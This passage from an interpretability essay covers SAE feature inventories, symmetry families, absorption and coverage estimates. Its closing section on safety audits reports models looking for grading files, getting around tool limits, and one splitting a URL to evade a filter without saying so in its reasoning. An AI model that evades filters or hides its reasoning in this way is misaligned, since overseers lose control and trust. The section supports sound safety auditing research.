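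The assumptions exclude most networks that interpretability researchers study. Mathematicians have proved identifiability for networks with tanh neurons and a few other types. The question remains open for deep networks with ReLU neurons, which replace negative values with zero, and for deep networks with ordinary attention. The theorem also doesn't cover networks with skip connections, which let activity bypass a layer and are present in most modern networks.

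A ReLU network can be equivariant to a symmetry without having every feature the symmetry predicts. Two ReLU neurons can pass a number through unchanged, because max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x. Four neurons, with filters pointing right, left, up and down, can do the same for a point in the plane. This network returns its input exactly, so it is equivariant to every rotation, but rotating its filters by 45 degrees gives four directions that are not in the layer. A search for those directions would report four gaps, all of them features that the network itself lacks.

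The theorem also does not determine how the group acts on each layer. If the first layer is invariant, for example, rotating a filter gives the same filter, so there are no other rotated copies to find.

Shahverdi and colleagues illustrated the theorem with small networks trained on photographs with an added penalty for breaking left-right symmetry. When the first layer used tanh neurons, most filters were symmetric or had a mirrored counterpart, sometimes with its sign flipped. When it used GELU neurons, a smooth relative of ReLU, many filters came in pairs with opposite signs, as expected if the layer was passing its input straight through.

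### Addition modulo 113

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 = 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and worked out how it solved the rest.

The network places each number on several circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a lies at the angle 2πka/113, so counting from 0 to 113 goes round the circle k times. Adding two numbers means adding their angles. The network then gives each possible answer c a score of roughly

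score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where the sum runs over the frequencies it has learned. Every cosine equals 1 at the correct answer. Frequencies k and 113 − k are equivalent, which leaves 56 to choose from.

These 56 frequencies form one family. Multiplying all the numbers by the same factor u turns a correct sum into another correct sum, because ua + ub = u(a + b). It also turns frequency k into frequency uk. Since 113 is prime, for any two frequencies, some factor turns one into the other. There are 112 factors, and two of them (1 and −1) leave a frequency unchanged, so by the orbit-stabilizer theorem the family has 112/2 = 56 members.

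The network used only frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. When Nanda and colleagues removed any of these from the scores, the loss rose significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. A decomposition that finds only these five frequencies is therefore complete for this computation, because the network does not use the other 51.

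A few frequencies are enough because a wrong answer that scores high at one frequency scores lower at others. With frequency 14 alone, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer's 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. If all five frequencies have equal weight, the wrong answer scores 1.4 in total and the correct one scores 5.

Four more networks, trained in the same way from other random starting points (seeds), used different frequencies.

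| Network | Frequencies used |
|---|---|
| Main | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

Together the networks used 17 different frequencies. If the same number of frequencies had been drawn at random for each network, the expected total would also be about 17. The multiplication symmetry therefore seems to hold for the distribution of networks, although each network breaks it.

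The individual networks did have another symmetry of the task. Adding the same amount to a and c leaves a + b − c unchanged, so every score stays the same. Multiplying by u changes the scores because it swaps the five frequencies for five others, though the correct answer still scores highest. A network can therefore answer correctly under every transformation without the exact equivariance that the layerwise theorem requires.

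### Why some networks learn the whole family

Wider, simpler networks can learn every frequency. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks with 512 neurons on all 529 sums modulo 23, and the neurons covered all 11 frequencies. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same result for a generalised version of the task, with neurons spread almost evenly over the frequencies.

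He and colleagues explain how each neuron acquires its frequency. A neuron's random starting weights contain a mixture of all frequencies, which grow in parallel. The frequency that comes to dominate tends to be the one that starts strongest and whose input and output weights are best aligned. With 512 neurons and 11 possible frequencies, every frequency almost certainly dominates in at least one neuron.

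Independent random selection can't explain the missing frequencies in the network trained modulo 113. It had 433 neurons that each responded mainly to one frequency. If each neuron's frequency had been selected independently and with equal probability from the 56 available, the chance of missing a given frequency would have been (55/56)⁴³³, or about 0.04%, but the network missed 51. One likely reason is weight decay, which shrinks the weights throughout training and so tends to eliminate frequencies the network doesn't need. The neurons also shared a learned embedding, the list of values that represents each number, so they could use only the frequencies it contained. The two experiments also differ in architecture and in the share of sums used for training, so comparing them does not isolate the cause.

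The order of the training examples also affects which frequencies become strong. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) studied addition modulo 9,973, which has 4,986 frequencies. With the examples sorted in steps of 99, about 40 frequencies became strong, and the strongest 14 were all multiples of 101, as expected from the sorting. With a fixed random order, 39 unrelated frequencies became strong. In both cases, the full set of sums was symmetric but the training order was not.

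The results for other group operations are similar. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to combine permutations of five objects. The possible features are the six non-trivial irreducible representations of the group, which have between one and six dimensions. These representations are not transformed copies of each other, so the list of candidates comes from theory and not from an orbit. Over 50 seeds, networks most often learned two of the six, usually the same two. Some learned different ones or more than two, but none learned the six-dimensional one.

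### Uneven data

Photographs mostly show people, animals and buildings upright, so they are not symmetric under rotation. This asymmetry matters less for early layers, because an edge detector receives a patch a few pixels wide, and such patches contain edges at every angle. A dog-head detector receives a much larger patch, in which the head is rarely upside down.

Suppose a detector lowers the loss by 0.5 on each image where it is useful, and keeping it adds a weight decay penalty of 0.001. If upright heads appear in 10% of images, a detector for them lowers the average loss by 0.05, well above the penalty. If upside-down heads appear in 0.1% of images, a detector for them lowers the average loss by only 0.0005, so the network does better without it. This fits the pattern in InceptionV1, where rotated copies are common in early layers and left-right pairs become more prominent later. Researchers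 should therefore estimate how often the feature each family member detects would occur in the training data before treating the family as complete.

### Measuring learned equivariance

The most direct measure is the error after a transformation:

E = average of m(f(gx), g f(x))

Here m is a distance, and the average runs over inputs x and transformations g. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022) developed several versions of this measure in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* and found that networks with random weights can score as more invariant than trained ones. A network that responds nearly the same way to everything will also respond the same way to a rotated image, so a low error means little unless the network distinguishes unrelated images.

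The result also depends on which units the measure compares. Kvinge and colleagues concluded that networks trained on rotated images do not usually become invariant through equivariant layers. But their main measure for ordinary networks compares each unit only with itself, so a perfect family of rotated copies would score badly. Bruintjes and colleagues' partner score avoids this problem. They also replaced cosine similarity with correlation, because cosine similarity rises with a layer's average activity even when the patterns match no better.

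For continuous transformations, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measure the effect of an extremely small change. If gₜ rotates an image by the angle t, the Lie derivative is

L(x) = d/dt [gₜ⁻¹ f(gₜx)] at t = 0

The error is zero if the output rotates exactly with the image, or stays the same when it should be invariant. The researchers square the error's length, divide by the number of outputs and average over images. They then use the chain rule from calculus to divide the error among the network's layers. Much of the error came from aliasing, in which a grid of pixels is too coarse for fine detail and turns it into a false coarse pattern. This pattern moves by the wrong amount when the image moves.

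A low score on upright photographs shows only that the network handles small rotations of upright photographs. It could still lack features for upside-down objects.

The evidence on what raises equivariance partly conflicts. Bruintjes and colleagues found that some kinds of augmentation and using fewer channels increased it in intermediate layers. Gruver and colleagues compared hundreds of trained models and found that larger, more accurate ones tended to be more equivariant. Transformers were often more equivariant than convolutional networks, the reverse of the ranking by partner scores. But the two studies measured different things. Bruintjes and colleagues matched units inside the network after whole-pixel shifts or quarter turns, while Gruver and colleagues mainly measured how the output responded to tiny changes. A network's output can be stable even if its intermediate layers contain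 few transformed copies.

### How transformers learn symmetries

In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) show how a network can lack a predicted feature. They trained small transformers to classify three-dimensional shapes, each given as a set of points, and varied how many transformed copies of each shape the training data contained.

The transformers needed relatively few copies to learn to ignore shifts, rotations and changes of size. Combinations of these were harder, and transformations that change angles, such as shearing, were hardest. For the three basic types, invariance also extended to larger transformations than any in the training data.

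For rotation, the researchers traced the invariance to attention. The attention score between points xᵢ and xⱼ is proportional to

xᵢᵀBxⱼ

where B is a learned matrix. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score depends only on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them, none of which changes when the whole shape rotates. B does not have to take exactly this form, because attention depends only on differences between scores. In a transformer trained with 16 rotated copies of each shape, the attention patterns for new shapes barely changed under rotation.

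A network that uses this method does not need a separate detector for each orientation, so its invariant output is not evidence that a family of rotated features exists. But these were small models of point sets, and transformers for photographs or text may work differently.

### A procedure for investigating a gap

The following steps help distinguish a feature that the inventory missed from one that the network lacks. They are listed roughly in order of increasing effort, and no single step is decisive.

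| Step | Suggests a missed feature | Suggests a real absence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transform the input | Activity changes as predicted | Activity shrinks or changes in another way |
| 2. Probe the activity | The probe works on new values | The probe does no better than with shuffled labels |
| 3. Examine the reconstruction error | The error contains most of the feature | Neither the activity nor the error contains it |
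| 4. Check other layers | This layer also has the feature | No layer has it, or only others do |
| 5. Retrain | Another SAE for the same network finds it | Other SAEs and similar networks also lack it |
| 6. Intervene | The output changes as the feature's meaning predicts | The effect is no larger than for a random direction |

Transforming the input tests whether the predicted symmetry holds in the network at all. In the network for addition modulo 113, tripling the inputs turns the five frequencies into 42, 8, 10, 13 and 43, and the network has only 42. A matrix fitted on some numbers to predict the activity after tripling would therefore do badly on other numbers, and there would be little reason to expect the rest of the family. If the activity doesn't change at all, the layer is invariant and has no partners to find. The test inputs should contain the feature in question, and even then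 a poor fit alone does not rule out the family.

A probe of the network's activity can succeed even when the network does not represent the feature. In the same network, the embedding gives each of the 113 numbers a list of 128 values. Unless one list is an exact combination of the others, a linear probe can fit any labels for the 113 numbers perfectly. The probe could then seem to find all 51 missing frequencies by amplifying tiny, meaningless differences between the lists. Testing it on numbers left out of its training would expose this.

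More flexible probes can compute the feature themselves. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, a probe that can square its inputs can produce frequency 28 from frequency 14. A flexible probe could also work out the angle of a curve from the weak responses of neighbouring detectors. Probes can also rely on a different property that occurs with the feature, such as sky at the bottom of photographs of upside-down dogs. The test inputs should therefore differ only in the predicted feature.

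A probe may also fail because it had too few examples or because the feature is present in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Failure is more informative when the same method succeeds on other members of the family. Chughtai and colleagues recovered almost exactly the matrices of the representations their network had learned, but could not recover the matrices of the other representations. If a probe finds the feature in the network's activity but not in the SAE's code, the SAE probably lost it, as seemed to happen with negation in one run on Qwen 2.5.

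**Examining the reconstruction error.** Let d be the predicted direction. Compare inputs that have the feature with otherwise similar inputs that don't, and calculate the share of the difference that the SAE leaves out:

r = d·(e₁ − e₀) / d·(x₁ − x₀)

Here x is the average activity, e is the average reconstruction error, and 1 and 0 mark inputs with and without the feature. If the activity differs by 2.0 along d and the reconstruction by 1.8, r is 0.1 and the SAE has captured most of the feature, perhaps with several latents. If the reconstruction doesn't differ at all, r is 1 and the SAE has missed the feature. If the activity hardly differs, r is meaningless and the feature is probably absent from that direction. Detecting the feature in the error doesn't show that the SAE missed it, because even a well-captured feature can leave a trace there.

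If the predicted feature is missing from the layer being studied but present in another, as with some circle sizes in InceptionV1, the inventory of the studied layer is correct without it, but an inventory of the whole network would need to include it.

If a new SAE trained on the same network with a different seed or size finds the feature, and the feature passes the other tests, the first inventory missed it. Retraining the network itself shows whether networks of this kind usually learn the feature, but not whether the original one did.

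Retraining a few networks may not be enough. If each network learns 4 of 56 frequencies at random, it takes 41 networks to have a 95% chance of seeing a particular frequency. By the same reasoning, finding the six-dimensional representation in none of 50 networks suggests that fewer than about 6% of such networks learn it. Changing the network's size can show whether it lacked room for the feature, though Chughtai and colleagues found that transformers learned fewer representations than simpler networks despite having more parameters.

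Comparisons between retrained networks should count features rather than neurons. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) changed how strongly the training signal reached each neuron in networks that learned addition modulo 31. The effective number of neurons in use rose from about 154 to 254 out of 256, but the networks still used the same method of adding angles on circles.

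The last step is to remove or change the activity along the predicted direction and measure the effect on the output. The effect can differ greatly between features that the network represents. In the main network of Chughtai and colleagues, removing one of the two learned representations raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, while removing the other raised it only to 0.0009.

Some features have almost no effect. The embedding of the network for addition modulo 113 contained a sixth frequency, but later parts of the network barely used it. A list of the features in the embedding should include this frequency, but an explanation of how the network adds could leave it out. A weak effect does not prove that a feature is absent, because another part of the network may carry the same information.

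## Lists with known members and what they say about the rest

Some families have no symmetry but have a known list of members, such as the London boroughs, the chemical elements and the letters of the alphabet. No transformation turns Camden into Hackney, so researchers cannot calculate where a missing borough's direction should lie. They can still write prompts about each borough and look for a latent that responds. The share of members they find is a pass rate for that list, and it does not by itself show how complete the whole inventory is.

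### Boroughs and elements

In the best-known test of this kind, from 2024, Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet prompts that ended with the name of a concept and took the five latents most active on the final token. Claude described what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether the description was specifically about the concept or part of it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but in their largest SAE, which had 34 million latents, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

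The search may have missed some latents, since a borough's latent could be the sixth most active or have a poor description. Several latents together may also identify a borough that has no latent of its own, just as latents for a decade and a final digit can together identify a year. The 60% therefore measures how many boroughs have a dedicated latent, which may be fewer than the SAE can distinguish.

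Other tests can give scores that are too high, because a larger dictionary has more chances of an accidental match. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched latents to labelled concepts in images and found that even untrained SAEs scored higher as they grew. The paper therefore subtracts the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

Templeton and colleagues also studied which concepts have a latent, using 100–200 concepts from each of four families: elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Elements mentioned often in the training text almost always had a latent, and rarely mentioned ones did not. In all three SAEs, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents (those active at least once in a sample of ten million tokens). The table applies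 this rule.

| Latents | Never active in the sample | Live latents | Frequency for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | About 1 in 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | About 1 in 3 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | About 1 in 12 million |

The largest dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the smallest but reached concepts only about 11 times as rare. When the researchers multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of live latents, the curves for the three SAEs nearly coincided. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

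These frequencies are approximate because the researchers counted words by searching for the name between two spaces, so "lead" the verb counted as the metal. The number of live latents is also uncertain. A latent that responds only to a token appearing once in 12 million has about a 43% chance of never being active in the ten-million-token sample, so some latents that look dead may just be rarely active.

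### How a letter's latent loses some of its words

A member of a list can have its own latent and still be poorly covered. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues showed this with the 26 letters in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and trained a linear probe for each letter on the model's activations at the word. They then looked for the SAE latent whose encoder weights best matched each probe. Each letter had one or two clear candidates, but these latents classified words less accurately than the probes in every SAE.

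In one SAE, latent 6510 was active on most words that start with S, but not on "short". Latent 1085, a latent for the word "short", was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. Removing latent 1085 affected the model's answer far more than removing any other latent. Removing it no longer had a significant effect when the researchers first took the "starts with S" part out of the latent's direction.

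Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, and it results from the sparsity penalty. As with the double curve neuron, when both features are present, one merged latent incurs a smaller penalty than two separate ones. Merging the two curves had a drawback when they appeared apart, but merging has none here, because "short" always starts with S. The SAE can use the merged latent for "short" and the letter's latent for other words that start with S, and still reconstruct everything perfectly.

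The researchers reproduced this with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When feature 1 occurred only alongside feature 0, the latent for feature 0 switched off whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 pointed along the sum of the two features' directions.

To measure absorption, they counted the words that the probe classified correctly even though none of the letter's latents was active, and where one other latent clearly carried the letter. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The count is probably too low because it leaves out words on which the letter's latent is only weakened. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, includes a version that also counts partial absorption. Dalili and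 Mahdavi extended the test from letters to other families of concepts.

A search for 26 letter latents could therefore find all 26 even though many of them fail on particular words. Finding these failures requires testing each latent on many different inputs. The same problem could affect a latent for London boroughs in general, which might be inactive on exactly the boroughs that have their own latents.

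### Another dictionary as the list

A second SAE can supply a list that includes concepts people haven't thought of. Leask and colleagues used one this way in their stitching experiments on GPT-2, with a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 to separate new latents from refinements of old ones. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE were new compared with an SAE half its size.

One of the new latents responds to the phrase "make sure". The closest latents in the smaller SAE had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. Both SAEs had larger errors on inputs where the "make sure" latent was active, but the increase was twice as large for the smaller SAE (0.59 against 0.29).

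The researchers added new latents to the smaller SAE, and used refinements to replace the similar latents already there. Alternating these two steps expanded the SAE from 768 latents to 12,288 through four doublings. Both steps reduced the error on average. Adding new latents increased the number of latents active on each input, while the swaps usually reduced it, as one would expect if refinements mostly describe old information more sparsely.

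Each doubling revealed latents that the previous dictionary lacked, so the largest dictionary is probably incomplete too. However, whether a latent counts as new or as a refinement depends on the threshold, which the researchers chose by looking at the data (0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2).

Leask and colleagues concluded that no single SAE size gives a complete list of basic features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a network's activity is a sparse sum of fixed basic features, and prove that under certain conditions a growing dictionary recovers these features roughly in order of how common they are. In tests on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers, about 70% of the latents in SAEs of size 4,000 had a match in every larger SAE, up to size 131,000.

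The theory also predicts that a broad feature lost as a dictionary grows will return once the dictionary is large enough. Peng and colleagues tested this on prefixes, places and species, which all have broad categories containing narrower ones. The largest or second-largest SAE recovered the features best at every level, and some broad features disappeared and then returned. This seems to conflict with the finding that absorption increases with dictionary size. However, the two studies used different kinds of model, and the theory requires a suitable sparsity setting, so larger dictionaries may help only when their sparsity is also right.

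### Variation between runs

Two SAEs of the same size can also produce different lists. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched latents in one SAE with latents in the other and counted a match as shared if the two latents' encoder weights and directions both had a similarity of at least 0.7. The SAEs shared 42% of their latents for a layer of Pythia 160M and 30% for a layer of Llama 3 8B. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of each SAE's latents appeared in none of the others. Some of these had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so any single run probably misses some interpretable features.

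Ecologists use a similar overlap to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and then see what fraction of a second catch is marked. Each Pythia SAE had 32,768 latents, so an overlap of 42% would suggest a total of about 78,000 features (32,768 / 0.42). This estimate isn't reliable, because it assumes that every feature is equally easy to find, and some features seem to appear in nearly every run and others in almost none. If each run found every feature with a probability of 42%, only about 1% of one SAE's latents would be missing from all eight others, but 35% were.

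Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, observed this split directly by training 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, partly because the model, the SAEs and the matching rule differed. Most latents reappeared either almost always or almost never. The unstable latents were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words. Removing the unstable latents did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones.

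The unstable latents also occupied much the same region of the activity space in every run. This suggests that different runs often divide the same information differently, as can happen with latents spread over a manifold. A latent that does not reappear in another run is therefore weaker evidence of missing information than a borough that the SAE cannot distinguish from its neighbours.

### What remains in the error

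Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on the two parts of the reconstruction error, the part that a linear function of the activity could predict and the part that it could not. The SAE trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed it less well and had less interpretable latents, so that part probably contains fewer features that a larger dictionary could learn. But it still matters, since both parts worsened the model's predictions in proportion to their size.

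The training text affects how much of the error is predictable. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared SAEs trained only on clinical text with general-purpose SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. The general-purpose SAEs had larger and more predictable errors, which suggests that they had missed medical features that a dictionary could represent. A general-purpose SAE that scores well on cities and animals may still cover medicine poorly.

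A feature can remain in the error for reasons other than rarity. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* shows that training can settle on a dictionary that omits a feature if the feature varies widely enough while the existing latents are inactive. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, adds that the error includes both structure poorly suited to a sparse dictionary and mistakes in fitting the dictionary. The size of the error therefore does not determine how many features are missing.

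### From a pass rate to unknown features

Suppose that 20 of London's 33 boroughs, counting the City of London as one, have a latent. The pass rate is 61%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 44% to 75%. The researchers tested every borough, so the pass rate for the boroughs has no sampling uncertainty. The interval would apply to a larger set of features if the boroughs were a random sample from it, but they are not.

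A perfect score gives a similar bound on the share of all features that are missing. If this share is q, the chance that n randomly chosen features are all present is (1 − q)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, so a perfect score would be unlikely if q were larger. Finding all 33 boroughs would give a bound of 9%, and finding all of 300 concepts would give 1%. In a network with ten million features, 1% would be 100,000 missing features.

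Both calculations also assume that the tested features are independent. Members of a family tend to appear in the same kinds of text, so an SAE that has learned one is more likely to have learned the others. Survey statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size. For n concepts in families of m members, where ρ is the correlation between members of the same family, it is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

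The table shows the effect on a perfect score for 300 concepts from ten families of 30.

| Correlation within families | Effective number of concepts | Bound on missing features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 16% |
| 1 | 10 | 30% |

With a single family, such as the boroughs, the effective number is close to one if the correlation is high.

More data from the same kinds of family would not correct for how researchers choose the families. Templeton and colleagues deliberately used concepts with an unambiguous one-word name, but many features have no such name, and many belong to no list. Nobody checking lists would have looked for "make sure", which researchers found only because a larger SAE had a latent for it.

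The pass rate can be almost useless for estimating an inventory's overall coverage when many features have no siblings. If a tenth of a network's features belong to families that researchers can test, and the inventory contains all of those, it could contain anywhere from 10% to 100% of the network's features. Researchers can narrow this range only if they have a reason to think that the untested features resemble the tested ones.

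There is some evidence that results on a list of known concepts may not carry over to the rest of a decomposition. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on different amounts of data with reference SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Yet both smaller amounts gave nearly the same results as the reference on a test of how well a single latent could identify each concept on a prepared list. Two SAEs can therefore do about equally well on known concepts and have very different latents elsewhere. This doesn't show which SAE is more complete, because the reference may also be wrong.

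### Matching by frequency

One fix is to measure the pass rate separately for common and rare concepts, then weight each rate by the number of features of that kind. Suppose a network has the following concepts, with ten times as many at each step down in frequency.

| Frequency | Concepts | Share with a latent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 tokens | 1,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10,000 | 90% |
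| 1 in 10 million | 100,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1,000,000 | 5% |

A researcher who tests 100 concepts from each of the first two rows will find latents for about 189 of the 200, or almost 95%. But the dictionary has latents for only 10% of all the concepts. Those latents cover 61% of concept occurrences in the text, which is why a dictionary like this can still reconstruct activity fairly well.

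Weighting corrects the estimate to 10% if the researcher tests concepts from all four rows. Without any concepts from the last row, overall coverage could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. The researcher could fill the gap by extending the curve from more common concepts. The results for Claude 3 Sonnet give this some support, because latents appeared at a similar concept frequency for elements, cities, animals and foods. If Peng and colleagues are right that dictionaries find features roughly in order of frequency, known families could show how far down that order a dictionary has reached.

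Whether an SAE recovers a feature depends on more than the feature's frequency. Words that start with S are very common, but their latent still fails on some of them because "starts with S" is a broad feature with narrower ones beneath it. A feature's strength also matters, and the SAE's design can matter even more. When Korznikov and colleagues made all 3,200 of their artificial features equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while a closely related design, BatchTopK, recovered three. Researchers would therefore have to measure the frequency curve again for each SAE.

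The weights are also unknown, because researchers can count how often a text mentions zinc but not how often an undiscovered feature occurs, or how many undiscovered features there are. The frequencies also depend on the choice of text. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on five collections of text and found that any two shared between 26% and 59% of their features.

Using latents from other SAEs could make the sample depend less on what people can name. A researcher could train several SAEs on the same layer, select latents at random from all but one, and test whether the remaining SAE represents the same information. Matching by frequency would then cover features such as "make sure" as well as boroughs and elements. The test should compare reconstructions as well as directions, to avoid counting a different division of the same information as a gap. The test would still miss any feature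 that all the SAEs lack, and SAEs with the same training objective are likely to lack many of the same rare features.

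## Completeness claims in safety audits

Safety auditors try to find out whether an AI model will behave dangerously after its release, but behavioural tests can miss things that it does very rarely. Anthropic studied this risk in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on how it tested the model. Researchers told the model to take a harmless action in 1% of its answers. When they suggested a way to make random choices, it took the action in 18 of 4,000 attempts. Without that suggestion, it never did. A model that could do the same with a harmful action, at a far lower rate, might pass thousands of tests.

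A complete feature inventory would let auditors examine everything the model represents without waiting for a rare behaviour to occur. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in 2025 that looking inside models might reveal what dangerous knowledge they contain and help block all jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety rules).

### Enumerative safety

"Enumerative safety" is the plan to list all of a model's features and show that none drives dangerous behaviour. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an Alignment Forum essay that criticises the plan, traces it to *Toy Models of Superposition* and to a later essay by Chris Olah.

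In *Toy Models*, Elhage and colleagues hoped that a full list of features would support claims about everything a network computes. They saw that the simplest such claim, that a model has no deception feature, would fail because a model that understands the world has to represent deception. An auditor might instead show that the deception features play no part in particular circuits.

Olah (2023) explained in *Interpretability Dreams* that ordinary testing falls short because machine learning usually measures average performance on a certain kind of data, while a safety claim such as "this model will never manipulate us" covers every possible input. A complete set of features might give researchers something finite to check. Olah called this idea vague and "highly speculative", and hoped that feature families would keep the long list of features manageable.

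Even with a complete list of features, auditors would have to label each one correctly and work out what the features do in combination. Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet for deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and backdoors in code. They warned against concluding much from this, because a model can have a feature for lying without telling lies.

Completeness also takes a lot of compute. Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe-SAIL* that safety concepts are rare in text and that a dictionary usually needs many more latents to capture rare concepts. *Domain specific SAEs* describes the usual approach as training ever wider SAEs on web text in the hope that the safety-relevant features will eventually appear.

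Several prominent researchers no longer expect complete inventories. Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that people who valued SAEs as a step towards enumerative safety probably had "a big update to make". Marks had never been sure that exhaustive interpretability would be much more useful than a vague, approximate kind. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on understanding models completely and now chooses tasks that researchers can test on current models. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

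### What auditors have searched for

Audits in 2025 and 2026 mostly used interpretability to look for particular problems. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which investigators looked for a hidden objective that other researchers had trained into a model. SAEs seemed useful, but Marks later noted that searching the training data by meaning also worked well. Nanda drew a similar lesson from Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model could tell it was being tested, where adding a direction to the model's activations worked better than more complex methods.

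For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained an SAE on one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Researchers listed concepts in advance, including deception, unsafe behaviour and awareness of being tested, and used pairs of contrasting texts to find a latent for each. They later added latents they had noticed while reading transcripts. They regularly sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and flagged those in which a latent's peak activity was in the top 1% of a reference set. Another Claude model grouped the flagged transcripts and filtered out harmless ones, and people read the most worrying groups.

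In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" latent was active while the model searched the computer for files about how its work would be graded. In another, the model could not finish a task with the tools it had, so it found another way to run commands while latents for "security bypass" and stealthy investigation were active.

These findings also show why it is hard to judge safety from a list of features. Latents related to breaking rules made bad behaviour more likely in some contexts, but in others they made it less likely, apparently because the model became more cautious. In one case, latents for evasion and secrecy were active while the model worked around a safety filter, but other evidence suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the latents tracked getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

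Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a different method, in which researchers trained probes for areas of concern chosen in advance and ran them on every transcript from most of the later training. They called this coverage much more comprehensive than before, by which they meant coverage of transcripts. Running a deception probe on more transcripts can catch more deception, but it cannot reveal a problem that nobody trained a probe to detect.

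The researchers also used a tool that describes a model's activity in words. In one test, a rule forbade Mythos 5 from using the internet directly, and a filter blocked its first attempt. The model then split the web address into pieces to evade the filter. It did not mention this in its written reasoning, but the tool's output referred to a "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter". Anthropic warned that such descriptions can contain invented details and are not reliable readings of a model's thoughts.

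*Qwen-Scope* (2026) uses an SAE's latents as a feature inventory to look for gaps in safety training data. It records which latents are active on the existing examples. Another model scores each latent's description for relevance to safety, and relevant latents that were never active become targets for new examples. The paper calls this coverage measure a first-pass estimate. A feature the SAE missed cannot become a target, so the result depends on how complete the inventory is.

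### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

In a 2025 Google DeepMind post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs help to detect harmful requests. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, some disguised with jailbreaks, and tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks absent from the training set. They expected probes that used only a few SAE latents to perform best on unfamiliar prompts, because such probes would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

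Instead, a linear probe on the layer's full activity did better on the unfamiliar prompts, scoring above 0.999 out of 1. Probes that used a few latents did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but less well on unfamiliar ones. The team then made research on improving SAEs a lower priority.

The results from probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction are more informative about completeness. These probes scored lower than probes trained on the original activity, and the table shows by how much.

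| SAE | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Trained further on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

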